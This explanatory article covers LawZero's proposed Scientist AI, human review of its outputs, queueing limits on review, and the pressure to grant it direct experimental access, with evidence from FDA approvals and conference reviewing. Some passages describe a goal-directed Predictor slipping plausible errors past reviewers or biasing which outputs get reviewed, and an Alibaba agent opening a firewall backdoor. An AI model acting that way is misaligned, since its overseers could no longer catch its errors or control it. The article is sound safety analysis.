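# Human review of a scientific AI's outputs and the pressure to give it direct experimental access

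## What a scientific predictor is and why people check its answers

Scientist AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that has no goals of its own and estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. A researcher could ask it whether a drug will work or what an experiment will show, and it would return a probability. People would still decide what to do and act on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the design as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own to reach goals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the paper's lead author, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, launched a nonprofit named LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

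A prediction has little practical value until someone uses it, and checking it first takes up the time of the few people able to judge it. Scientists, companies and governments can therefore gain by skipping the check and connecting the system directly to simulators, computers and laboratories. How much safety they would lose depends on the purpose of the check.

An earlier, related idea is "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2012. Much of the work on oracles since then has concerned how to contain a superintelligence that already exists. Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed another, "tool AI", software that works out and displays a course of action and leaves the user to carry it out, though researchers still dispute whether such tools would remain tools.

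### The Predictor, the Scaffold and the Guardrail

The core of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is a sentence about rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. That number is a probability about the weather, whereas a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, computes probabilities about which words come next in a text.

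Much of this difference comes from the training data. A step called contextualization labels direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven theorems as facts. It labels everything else as a communication act, a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat is therefore treated as evidence about its author, and the network still has to infer the Earth's shape. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations and reweighting each one by how well it accounts for the data. Training must also satisfy consequence-invariance, which means that it never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its released answers.

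The Scaffold, ordinary code that people can inspect, surrounds the Predictor. It selects which questions to put to the network and which answers to release. It runs the Guardrail, an automatic check that withholds an answer when releasing it would add too much to the predicted risk of a named harm.

LawZero illustrates all three with a query about poison. A user enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that number, the Scaffold obtains two more estimates, the probability of harm if the user receives the answer and the probability if the user receives nothing. The first of these is 30%, far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction".

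Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the rule a precise form. Write H for the harm that the designers have named. The Scaffold withholds an answer when

logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. LawZero's example gives no figure for the risk with no answer. If it were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, and any threshold below that would block the release. The scale is sensitive to rare disasters: an increase from one in a million to one in a thousand scores 6.9, well above the increase from 1% to 30%.

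### Three ingredients of agency

The claim that such a system is safer than an agent depends on an explanation of what makes agents dangerous. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues name three factors, each a matter of degree.

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the means by which a system can affect the world. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, contrast a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model on the internet, which can send emails, query databases and execute code.
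- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has one, because it favours winning. A program that learns to sort images purely from observed frequencies does not, but it acquires one if its designers make mistakes on one category count double.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (means of acting) to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most forms of loss of control. A brilliant system with strong goals cannot do anything without affordances, and a system with every affordance but no goals has no reason to push events in any particular direction. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. Its training aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and its output format leaves little room for action because each question has a single best probability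 as its answer. Fully removing either goals or affordances would be enough, but the designers restrict both because agency comes in degrees and they want redundancy.

However, a system's affordances never fall to zero. Even a system sealed inside one computer affects the world through the people who read its answers. An election forecast, for example, can shift the election. Researchers have worried about this since the earliest work on oracles. The human check belongs at this point because the reader is the one affordance that the design cannot remove.

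### The research cycle

Science needs experiments, and a system that only predicts cannot perform any. In their section on scientific research, Bengio and colleagues say that people can perform them instead. Their cycle begins with data, from which the system forms competing theories and assigns a weight to each. The weight is proportional to the probability the theory gives the observed data, multiplied by a prior that favours short theories. Every additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten additional bits cut it by a factor of 1,024.

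Next come the experiments that would tell the theories apart. The measure of a good one is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories:

information gain = H(theories) − expected H(theories, given the result),

where H is here entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Take two theories that are equally probable, which makes one bit of uncertainty. If the first predicts a positive result with 90% probability and the second with 10%, either result leaves one theory at 90%, and the experiment gains about 0.53 bits on average. An experiment on which both theories predict the same thing gains nothing, however impressive the apparatus.

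Nobody can list and score every possible experiment, so the 2025 design includes a separate network, an experiment generator, that is more likely to propose experiments with higher information gain. Another network estimates that gain. It learns from synthetic cases, in which the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory from the current distribution, then a result that would follow if that theory were correct. A Guardrail screens the proposals for dangerous or unethical experiments. People then perform or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

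This seems slightly at odds with the 2026 overview, in which Fornasiere and colleagues write that the system does not seek new experiments at all. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, it averages over both. The two accounts are compatible if the goal of deciding between the theories comes from outside the Predictor. A scientist, or code that a scientist wrote, would query the system about which experiment could distinguish them, and it would answer as it would any other question.

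Other researchers divide the work in a similar way without sharing the safety argument. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes a mode of research in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Zitnik also notes that in mathematics and program search a computer can verify a candidate answer at negligible cost, while in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A human step in the cycle will therefore take up a much larger share of the total time in mathematics and program search than in biomedicine.

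### Why add a human check

The review gate is the rule that a person must check an output before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than just having people perform the experiments, since a technician could run everything on a list without judging any of it.

The human review gate is separate from the Guardrail, though both stand between the Predictor and the world. The Guardrail is software that filters the Predictor's answers, and it is part of the formal safety argument of 2026. In that argument, Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, an upper limit on the probability that training produces a Predictor whose answers remain dangerous after filtering. The theorem does not include human reviewers, so adding or removing them would not change the limit.

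Bengio was sceptical of human checking from early on. Bengio's essay *AI Scientists*, which predates the 2025 paper, starts from the problem that tests before release cover a finite number of questions and don't show what happens on the rest. Examining each output before it takes effect would solve that problem, but Bengio held that this "cannot work practically" with human checkers and concluded that the process needs automation. In the 2025 paper, people are involved only when a Guardrail refers an ambiguous or high-risk query to them.

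The case for a review gate therefore has to rest on what the automatic protections don't cover, which is a fair amount. The theorem concerns hidden goals inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, agents that somebody builds around the Predictor, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The Guardrail screens for harm, not error, so a false claim about a catalyst passes if it seems unlikely to cause harm, and it may take a chemist to notice that the claim is false.

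The evidence is incomplete even on hidden goals. The theorem assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among networks that fit the training target equally well, and that training does not favour them by accident. In practice, nobody can directly compute how rare they are or how much training favours them. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not establish it. A network might also hold information that never appears in its stated probabilities or explanations. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem the 2026 paper solves only in part.

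Existing systems give some reason to take the gap seriously. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* begins with an AI agent at Alibaba that, according to its developers, connected to an outside address and in effect opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. A Predictor would be trained very differently, so this is weak evidence about how one would behave, but it is better evidence that a developer can fail to notice what a system has learned to do until the system does it.

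Another reason to want a human reviewer in particular is that the Guardrail takes its risk estimates from the Predictor, so it fails as a filter when the Predictor understates harm. Human reviewers also make mistakes, from fatigue, ignorance or misplaced trust, but those mistakes do not come from the same network.

### Two legs that each suffice, and two that are both needed

A safety leg is one of several separate reasons for thinking that a system will not cause harm, such as "The Predictor has no goals" or "A competent person checks every output." Two legs can support that conclusion in different ways. If each is enough by itself, harm requires both to fail. If the conclusion needs both, it fails when either leg does, so the second leg adds another way to go wrong. If each leg has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other, the first arrangement fails 1% of the time and the second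 19%.

In the 2025 argument about agency, removing goals and removing affordances would each prevent most of the danger. The 2026 theorem, however, needs all of its premises about rarity, training and neutral data to hold for its limit to mean much. Bengio and colleagues add a simpler fallback result for readers who doubt the premise that training does not favour dangerous Predictors. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the system becomes as safe as that posterior would be behind a Guardrail. The fallback is only partly independent of the theorem, since both require the Guardrail to be adequate when its estimates are ideal.

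Human review is attractive as a self-sufficient leg because reviewers would still stop the harmful outputs if the Predictor turned out to have goals after all. This requires their catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong outputs that they stop, to be high without help from the other leg, even in the worst case. But a Predictor with goals, unlike one without them, could deliberately produce errors that look right to a reviewer. Review is therefore likely to be weakest when the first leg has failed, which makes the 1% in the example above too optimistic.

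### Experimental access

Experimental access means that the system's outputs can start a simulation, a program or a physical experiment without a person approving each one. A search for a new drug could use all three.

With a simulator, the system sets the inputs of a model that somebody else has built, such as a model of how a molecule binds to a protein, and gets back a predicted result. Code execution is broader because the system writes a program that a computer runs, and the program can affect anything the computer can reach, including stored files, other machines and the internet. With laboratory access, the system sends its output to robots or automated instruments, which mix real substances and can use up or damage real things.

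None of the three requires a change to the Predictor. The Scaffold can call other tools by definition, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns actions such as searching and tool use to this separate, auditable code, overseen by a Guardrail. An operator could keep the Guardrail and remove only the human reviewer.

Any form of access also makes a closed loop possible, in which the system carries out the research cycle without people, choosing an experiment, receiving the result and choosing the next one. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe nearly the same setup, with the system's own outputs and new observations going into its next query, as the way to turn a Scientist AI into an agent.

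## How review capacity limits useful output, and what waiting costs

An operator's gain from removing the reviewer depends largely on how long outputs wait for review. That wait depends on review capacity, the number of outputs the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. Even a team that keeps up on average will have a queue, which becomes very long as the team approaches full capacity.

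### The queue in front of the reviewers

Treat the review team as a single server that checks one output at a time, in order of arrival, and finishes 20 a day on average. This figure is illustrative, as are all the numbers in the worked examples that follow. If outputs arrive at random and checking times vary, queueing theory gives

average time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals),

where both rates are per day and the time includes the check itself.

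| Arrivals per day | Capacity in use | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 days | 4 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 day | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 days | 99 |
| 19.9 | 99.5% | 10 days | 199 |

The team has some spare time in every row, but random arrivals sometimes bunch together, and a team with little slack takes a long time to catch up. A team with room for four more outputs a day clears a chance surplus of ten in about two and a half days, while a team with room for only a tenth of an output a day takes about 100 days.

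If 20 or more outputs arrive each day, the backlog grows without limit. If 200 arrive each day, the team reviews 20, so the backlog grows by 180 a day and nine tenths of the outputs never get reviewed. A Scientist AI could easily produce that many, because ordinary code can generate questions for the Predictor automatically.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes scientific publishing in similar terms. It defines "verification pressure" as the rate of new claims, multiplied by the effort needed to check one and divided by the community's capacity for checking. With 200 outputs a day and capacity for 20, the pressure is 10. Once the pressure exceeds 1, people can check only a selection of claims. They can in principle check most claims when it is below 1, although the table shows that the wait is already long at 0.99.

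Computers can do part of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which computers handle 20% of it at any volume and people have capacity for half of the rest, so 60% gets done. If people had capacity for only a tenth of the rest, as in the case of 200 arrivals, 28% would get done.

The formula for time in the system assumes that arrivals are independent of one another and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI drafts in workplaces and use a more general formula:

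average wait before checking = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average checking time,

where ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² is the variance of the checking time divided by the square of its mean. The exponential case has c² = 1. If every check took exactly the same time, c² would be 0 and the wait at 19.8 arrivals would fall from about 5 days to 2.5. If a few checks took so long that c² reached 4, it would rise to about 12.4 days. Uneven arrivals, such as a batch of results every Monday, lengthen the wait in a similar way. Only if arrivals and checking times were both perfectly regular would nothing wait until arrivals exceeded 20 a day.

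The model also assumes that any reviewer can check any output. Suppose instead that the team has ten specialists, each covering a different subject and finishing two checks a day. If 19 outputs a day are spread evenly over the subjects, each specialist receives 1.9, and an output spends an average of 10 days in the system instead of about one. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the real limit is often a small group of senior reviewers or specialists, so a team with many reviewers can still have little capacity.

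Near full capacity, a queue takes a very long time to reach these averages. A team that started with an empty queue would need several years to get close to the average for 19.8 arrivals a day, and about two decades for 19.9. Until then, the current backlog is a better guide to the wait. An output that arrives behind 99 others will take about 5 days, whatever the long-run average is.

Missed errors can use up capacity too. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an error that escapes review may return to the same team as correction work. If one output in a hundred came back and each took half a day of the team's time, capacity would fall from 20 outputs a day to about 18. A team receiving 19 outputs a day would then have a growing backlog instead of a one-day wait.

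*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes automatic routing that sends reviewers only as much work as they have capacity for, so that review time never exceeds a fixed limit, however many submissions arrive. This keeps reviewers from having to rush, but it doesn't shorten the backlog, which stays stable only while admitted work arrives more slowly than reviewers can finish it.

### Why faster prediction helps little

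Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computer programs, gives the benefit of accelerating one step in a longer process:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that the step takes and s is the factor by which it accelerates. Suppose an answer takes ten hours, nine for computation and one for checking. Making the computation ten times faster cuts the total to 1.9 hours, an overall speed-up of 5.3. Making it 100 times faster cuts the total to 1.09 hours, a speed-up of 9.2. No computer could make the whole process more than ten times faster, because the hour of checking remains.

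Meanwhile, removing the check becomes more attractive as computation gets faster. At the start, removing it would save one hour in ten. Once the computation is 100 times faster, removing it would make the process another 12 times faster. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this argument using high-frequency trading as an example. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions, and the gain from replacing the overseer increases as the AI improves.

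Amdahl's law overstates the speedup here because it assumes the check always takes an hour. Faster computation usually produces more outputs, which lengthen the review queue. If better software raised arrivals from 16 a day to 19.8, the average time in review would rise from 0.25 days to 5, and the added delay could easily exceed the hours saved on computation.

Waiting for review takes up a much smaller share of the total time when another step is slow. A five-day wait before a six-month laboratory study adds less than 3% to the total. The pressure to remove reviewers to save time should therefore be strongest where tests are fast, as with simulations and programs, and weaker for long biological experiments.

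### Choosing which outputs to review

A team that cannot check everything can still recover much of the value if a few outputs are worth far more than the rest and the team reviews those first. Suppose ten of the 200 daily outputs are worth $100,000 each and the other 190 are worth $1,000 each. Reviewing 20 at random recovers, on average, a tenth of the $1.19 million total. Reviewing the 20 most valuable recovers $1.01 million, or 85%. If all 200 were worth the same, ranking them by value would recover no more than choosing at random.

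Ranking also helps a team that is just keeping up. At 19.9 arrivals a day, an output takes ten days on average. If five of each day's arrivals are urgent and always go to the front of the queue, they take about a tenth of a day each, while the others take about 13 days. The overall average doesn't change, but the delay shifts to the outputs that lose the least from waiting.

However, something has to rank the outputs before reviewers read them, and the obvious candidate is the system itself. The Scaffold could ask the Predictor how likely each output is to be correct and how much it would be worth. The reviewers would then depend on the network they are supposed to check. If its ranking placed only seven of the ten valuable outputs in the top 20, the recovered value would fall from 85% to 60%, and the reviewers would not notice the loss because they never open the other 180. If they used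 two of their 20 daily places for random picks from those 180, they would find one of the three missing outputs about once a month.

What happens to the unreviewed outputs determines how dangerous this dependence is. If nobody can use them, a bad ranking wastes value but lets no harmful output through. If the operator instead releases most outputs immediately and sends reviewers only those the Predictor rates as risky, a Predictor that understates a danger also keeps the dangerous output from the reviewers. Reviewers are valuable partly because their mistakes don't come from the same network, but they can't correct the Predictor's mistakes on outputs they never see.

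Bartolucci and Vivo find that congestion pushes reviewers towards this second arrangement. As the queue lengthens, each check delays more work, so it becomes rational for reviewers to read only the riskier drafts and pass the others unread. A Predictor that had goals would keep some influence even under a strict review gate, because it could choose which 20 true answers people see first.

### When a review is worth its cost

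Reviewing an output has two costs: the reviewer's time and the cost of delay, the value lost for each unit of time that a correct and useful output waits. To see when a review pays, compare it with immediate release. Immediate release carries an expected harm equal to the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Review leaves only the share of that harm that the reviewers miss. Review is therefore the better choice when

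harm probability × catch rate × size of harm > reviewer cost + daily cost of delay × days waited.

Suppose one output in 1,000 would cause $10 million of harm, and reviewers stop 70% of these. Each review then prevents $7,000 of harm on average. If a review costs $500 and each day of delay costs $1,000, review is worthwhile as long as the delay is shorter than 6.5 days.

At 19.8 arrivals a day, the output spends 5 days in the system and the review produces a net gain of $1,500. At 19.9, it spends 10 days and the review produces a net loss of $3,500. The half-percent increase in traffic means the review is no longer worthwhile, even though the output's risk hasn't changed.

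The decision also depends on who bears the harm. An operator that pays for all of the delay but only a tenth of the harm counts $700 of prevented harm instead of $7,000. After the reviewer's $500, the remaining $200 covers 0.2 days of waiting, and the wait exceeds that once arrivals pass 15 a day. Between 15 and about 19.85 arrivals a day, review would benefit society as a whole but cost the operator money.

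The rule is flawed even on its own terms, because it takes the wait as given when every output that joins the queue delays the ones behind it. The average number of outputs in the system is arrivals/(capacity − arrivals), which increases at a rate of capacity/(capacity − arrivals)². At 19.8 arrivals a day, this rate is 500, so one more output adds about 500 days of waiting in the long run. Only 5 of those days are the output's own wait, and the rest are delays to other outputs. A manager who counted both would send only about 18.2 outputs a day to review, when the average time in the system is still under 0.6 days, and would have to release or withhold the rest without a review.

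Congestion also affects how thorough a check should be. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each additional hour of review catches fewer errors than the one before. Suppose each additional minute finds the same fraction of the harmful outputs still undetected. Halving the time per check would then lower the catch rate from 70% to about 45%, but it would double capacity to 40 a day. At 19.8 arrivals a day, the wait would almost disappear, and the net gain per review would rise from $1,500 to about $4,200. By this calculation, the shorter check is better, even though it lets through almost twice as many harmful outputs.

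### Irreversible harm and poorly known probabilities

An insurer could accept that result because losses of $10 million average out over many outputs, but an irreversible disaster does not. Suppose each output also has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. With a catch rate of 70%, the break-even wait rises from 6.5 days to about 706, and nearly all of the increase comes from a probability that nobody could measure. For harms of this kind, the rule's result depends mostly on a guess, so a fixed requirement for careful review is easier to defend than a calculation for each output.

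Reviewers have a good reason to delay an output if they will know more about it tomorrow, because they can still release it then but cannot recall it once it is in use. This common argument for delay is weak if the output sits in a queue and nobody learns anything about it. Delay can also be irreversible, for example for a patient who dies before a treatment arrives.

More ordinary risks are also uncertain. If the probability of a $10 million harm could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the break-even wait ranges from 0.2 to 69.5 days. If those two extremes are equally likely, it is about 35 days, because the higher probability contributes almost all of the expected harm. This kind of uncertainty therefore favours more review, and experience reduces it slowly. After checking 3,000 outputs and finding none harmful, a team could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about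 1 in 1,000 are harmful. Checking that many would take 150 days at 20 a day, and the conclusion assumes that the team would have recognised a harmful output.

The harm probability and the catch rate are also connected, since a Predictor with goals could be both more dangerous and harder to catch. With a harm probability of 1 in 100 and a catch rate of only 10%, the break-even wait is 9.5 days, not much longer than for the far safer system in the original example. The wait is this short because the review would prevent so little harm. Each reviewed output would still carry an expected harm of $90,000, so the sensible choice would probably be to release nothing. The rule leaves out that option because it compares review only with immediate release.

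Bengio and colleagues also warn that if the Guardrail judges outputs one at a time, many releases that are acceptable individually could together add up to a large risk. Suppose 500 releases each added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, and these increases summed. Each would look negligible, but together they would make a one-in-a-million disaster about 150 times more likely. The formal safety argument therefore needs a separate condition on the whole sequence of releases, and a human review team would need someone to examine the outputs together.

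### Slow approval and harmful approval of drugs

Drug regulation provides figures on both sides of this trade-off. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Approving a harmful drug injures patients, and so does delaying a good one. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees that fund more FDA staff and the agency works to deadlines. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, from KFF Health News, reports that average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

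Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated the legislation's effects from data on drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals. They converted the economic gains from faster access into health benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life years saved. They estimated a loss of at most 56,000 life years, assuming that the legislation caused every later safety withdrawal and that no patient benefited from a withdrawn drug. Even the smallest gain is 2.5 times the largest loss. However, the estimate of harm covers only drugs that later left the market, so it omits any harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

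In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the deadlines themselves caused harm. FDA approvals clustered just before the deadline, and those drugs later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The paper's evidence from advisory committees suggests that the deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation, when the agency settles warning labels and plans for managing risks.

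An earlier study by Carpenter and two other colleagues had provoked a public dispute in 2008. The trade magazine MM+M reported its main finding, that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline (about 14 drugs) later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others (six or seven drugs). The FDA replied with its own figures. CTV News reported that these showed somewhat more withdrawals among the drugs approved near the deadline, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them. Because so few drugs had safety problems, the comparison depends heavily on how a few cases are classified.

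The two sets of findings are compatible because the 1992 law both added staff and set deadlines. More staff can shorten the wait without letting more problems through, while a hard deadline can shorten it by making the review less thorough. Philipson and colleagues evaluated the law as a whole, so their result is not evidence that deadlines alone would save lives. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of faster decisions could outweigh the harm from deadlines.

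They also explain why an agency might favour speed too much. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, and a funding cut may follow. The damage from a poor decision appears slowly, if at all, and is hard to measure. The manager of an AI review team would face the same imbalance, because the backlog is always visible while missed errors might surface years later.

The right balance also varies with what patients lose by waiting. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used data on the burden of each disease to quantify the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. They calculated which clinical trial design would minimise the expected harm. The conventional standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. Their optimum was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no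 good treatment, and 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver. For prostate cancer it was only 1.2%, stricter than the convention. A single threshold for all outputs of a scientific AI would probably also be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes a pilot announced in June 2025 that aimed to cut FDA reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that matched national priorities. The FDA issued vouchers for 22 drugs and has approved 12 of them, several at least eight months early. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the agency had shelved the pilot, but the health department denies this. Drugs in the pilot faced the same approval standards as others, but their selection drew scrutiny over possible favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example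 on prices. Whoever ranks the cases in a priority queue has a lot of power, whether that is an official or a Predictor.

The agency is also short of reviewers. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, attributes the vacancies to a mass exodus the year before that included layoffs and early retirements. Such losses matter most when a team has little spare capacity. In the queue example, if a team with 19 arrivals a day lost a twentieth of its capacity, its one-day wait would become a backlog that keeps growing.

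Drug approval is an imperfect guide to reviewing AI outputs. The 2008 comparison covered 313 drugs approved since 1993, about as many outputs as the example team would check in 16 days. Each drug had also been through trials in people before the FDA decided on it, whereas an AI prediction may not have been tested experimentally. The drug figures show that waiting can cause more deaths than faster approval does, but they come from a setting where most bad candidates had already failed.

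### When withholding an answer does harm

The formal safety argument for Scientist AI does not account for the cost of waiting. Bengio and colleagues state that the Guardrail's rule assumes withholding is the conservative option and inaction is the default. They write that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding carries its own risks. If the Guardrail controls actions rather than answers, it needs a cautious default action.

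Their definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the same baseline, a system that never answers. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its filtered answers raise the log-odds of the named harm too far above their level under that system. A system that never answers therefore has zero added risk, no matter how many people its answers could have saved.

Whether the Guardrail blocks an answer depends heavily on which harm the designers name. Suppose a doctor asks about a treatment that would kill 2% of patients with a certain disease, when 5% would die without it. If the named harm is death caused by the treatment, and the probability of that harm without an answer is 1 in 10,000, releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 5.3 and the Guardrail will probably block it. If the named harm is death from any cause, releasing the answer lowers the log-odds by about 0.9 and the Guardrail allows it.

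The assumption that withholding is always safe matters more with a human review gate, because every output in the queue is withheld until somebody checks it. Under that assumption, a ten-day wait is as safe as a ten-minute one, and the formal argument gives an operator no reason to hire another reviewer. The Guardrail's formula has no term for time, so the harm from delay has to be calculated separately, for example with the break-even rule.

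For much of science, it is reasonable to assume that withholding a prediction leaves the world no worse off. If nobody knew about a new catalyst last week, waiting another week does no new harm. The assumption becomes weaker once people rely on the system. A hospital that uses it to warn of dangerous drug combinations may have stopped checking for them in other ways, so withholding a prediction would remove a protection. A researcher who gets no answer might also turn to a less careful AI model and act on its answer instead of waiting.

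Designers could include these effects by defining harm more broadly, for example as death from any cause. The Predictor would then have to estimate what happens when people don't get its answer, and the decision to release the answer would depend on that estimate. If the Predictor overestimated the harm of withholding an answer, the Guardrail would let through dangerous answers that the narrower definition would have stopped.

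## What reviewers of machine-made science manage in practice

Whether human review can keep up, and how much protection it gives, depends on how fast outputs arrive compared with how fast people can check them, and on what share of the bad outputs people stop. Researchers can measure both. The evidence on volume comes from surveys, conferences and laboratories, and most of the evidence on accuracy comes from medicine and journal peer review. None of it involves a Scientist AI, so the figures apply to one only roughly.

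### More ideas than scientists can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

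The difference may depend partly on how each field tests its ideas. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that computational fields can complete the whole research cycle on a computer, although they still need computing power and good data. Nearly a quarter of the scientists said their main constraint was physical experimentation or data collection, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

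Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Hall reports that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. At these rates, most scientists still save time overall.

The survey has several weaknesses. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they estimated their own savings. Codreanu and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, which matters because a backlog of poor ideas does almost no harm. Codreanu suspects that most are plausible enough to investigate.

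Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests that scientists give more attention to answers that are harder to judge. They may also have checked answers to the other two thirds, since a chat log can't show whether someone read an answer carefully or tested it in a laboratory.

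### Twice as many theory papers

Theoretical computer science has no laboratory stage, so the time people need to read and understand results is easier to see at its conferences. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, reports about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. It gives 1,200 to 1,600 as a reasonable forecast for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, so submissions roughly doubled and exceeded the forecast range even with the new rules in force.

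The programme committee has 99 members. The new total is about 17 papers per member, compared with eight at the earlier volume. If three people read each paper, each member would read about 50. STOC set the submission deadline for 2 November 2026 and promised decisions by 1 February 2027, so each member would have to read nearly four papers a week for 13 weeks. Outside reviewers take on some of this work, but they come from the same small field.

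Most of the new rules limit submissions or make authors do more of the work. Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, to encourage people to submit finished work they are willing to defend. Authors must also provide a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the result, because AI tools now let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, so reviewers will probably use them mainly when they doubt that the authors understand their paper.

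Submissions also rose by 50% and 66% at two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, according to STOC's figures. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major conference in the field. A per-author limit does little about growth in the number of authors, which may be why both conferences grew so much in the year they introduced one.

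These are counts of all submissions, and nobody has separated the papers written mostly by AI from the rest. STOC's organisers attribute the pressure to AI, which is plausible given the timing. Reviewers have AI too, and Feige (2026) argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that it can improve the speed and quality of reviewing. Reviewing capacity may therefore be rising along with submissions, though STOC still expects its reviewers to evaluate the work themselves.

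Computers can verify some proofs, but people still need to read them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) quotes Thang Luong, who led one of the company's mathematics projects, warning of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

### Predicted and tested candidates

The gap between what computers propose and what people test is far larger in laboratory science. MIT researchers looking for new antibiotics used AI to design more than 36 million possible compounds and screened them by computer (MIT News). They then had 24 of them made (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025).

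*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a search for proteins that attach to GM2A, a protein implicated in an inherited disease. An AI agent was allowed up to 1,000 designs. The team selected 90 of them for testing and obtained measurements on 89.

Materials scientists have the largest stock of untested predictions. Three public databases each list about 100,000 compounds that calculations predict to be stable. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) scored predicted compounds by how likely a laboratory was to make them successfully, found several hundred good candidates and tried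 to make 16.

| Work | Candidates | Tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, antibiotics | over 36 million | 24 | 7 |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, proteins that bind GM2A | up to 1,000 | 89 | 9 |
| Prein and colleagues, materials | several hundred | 16 | 7 |
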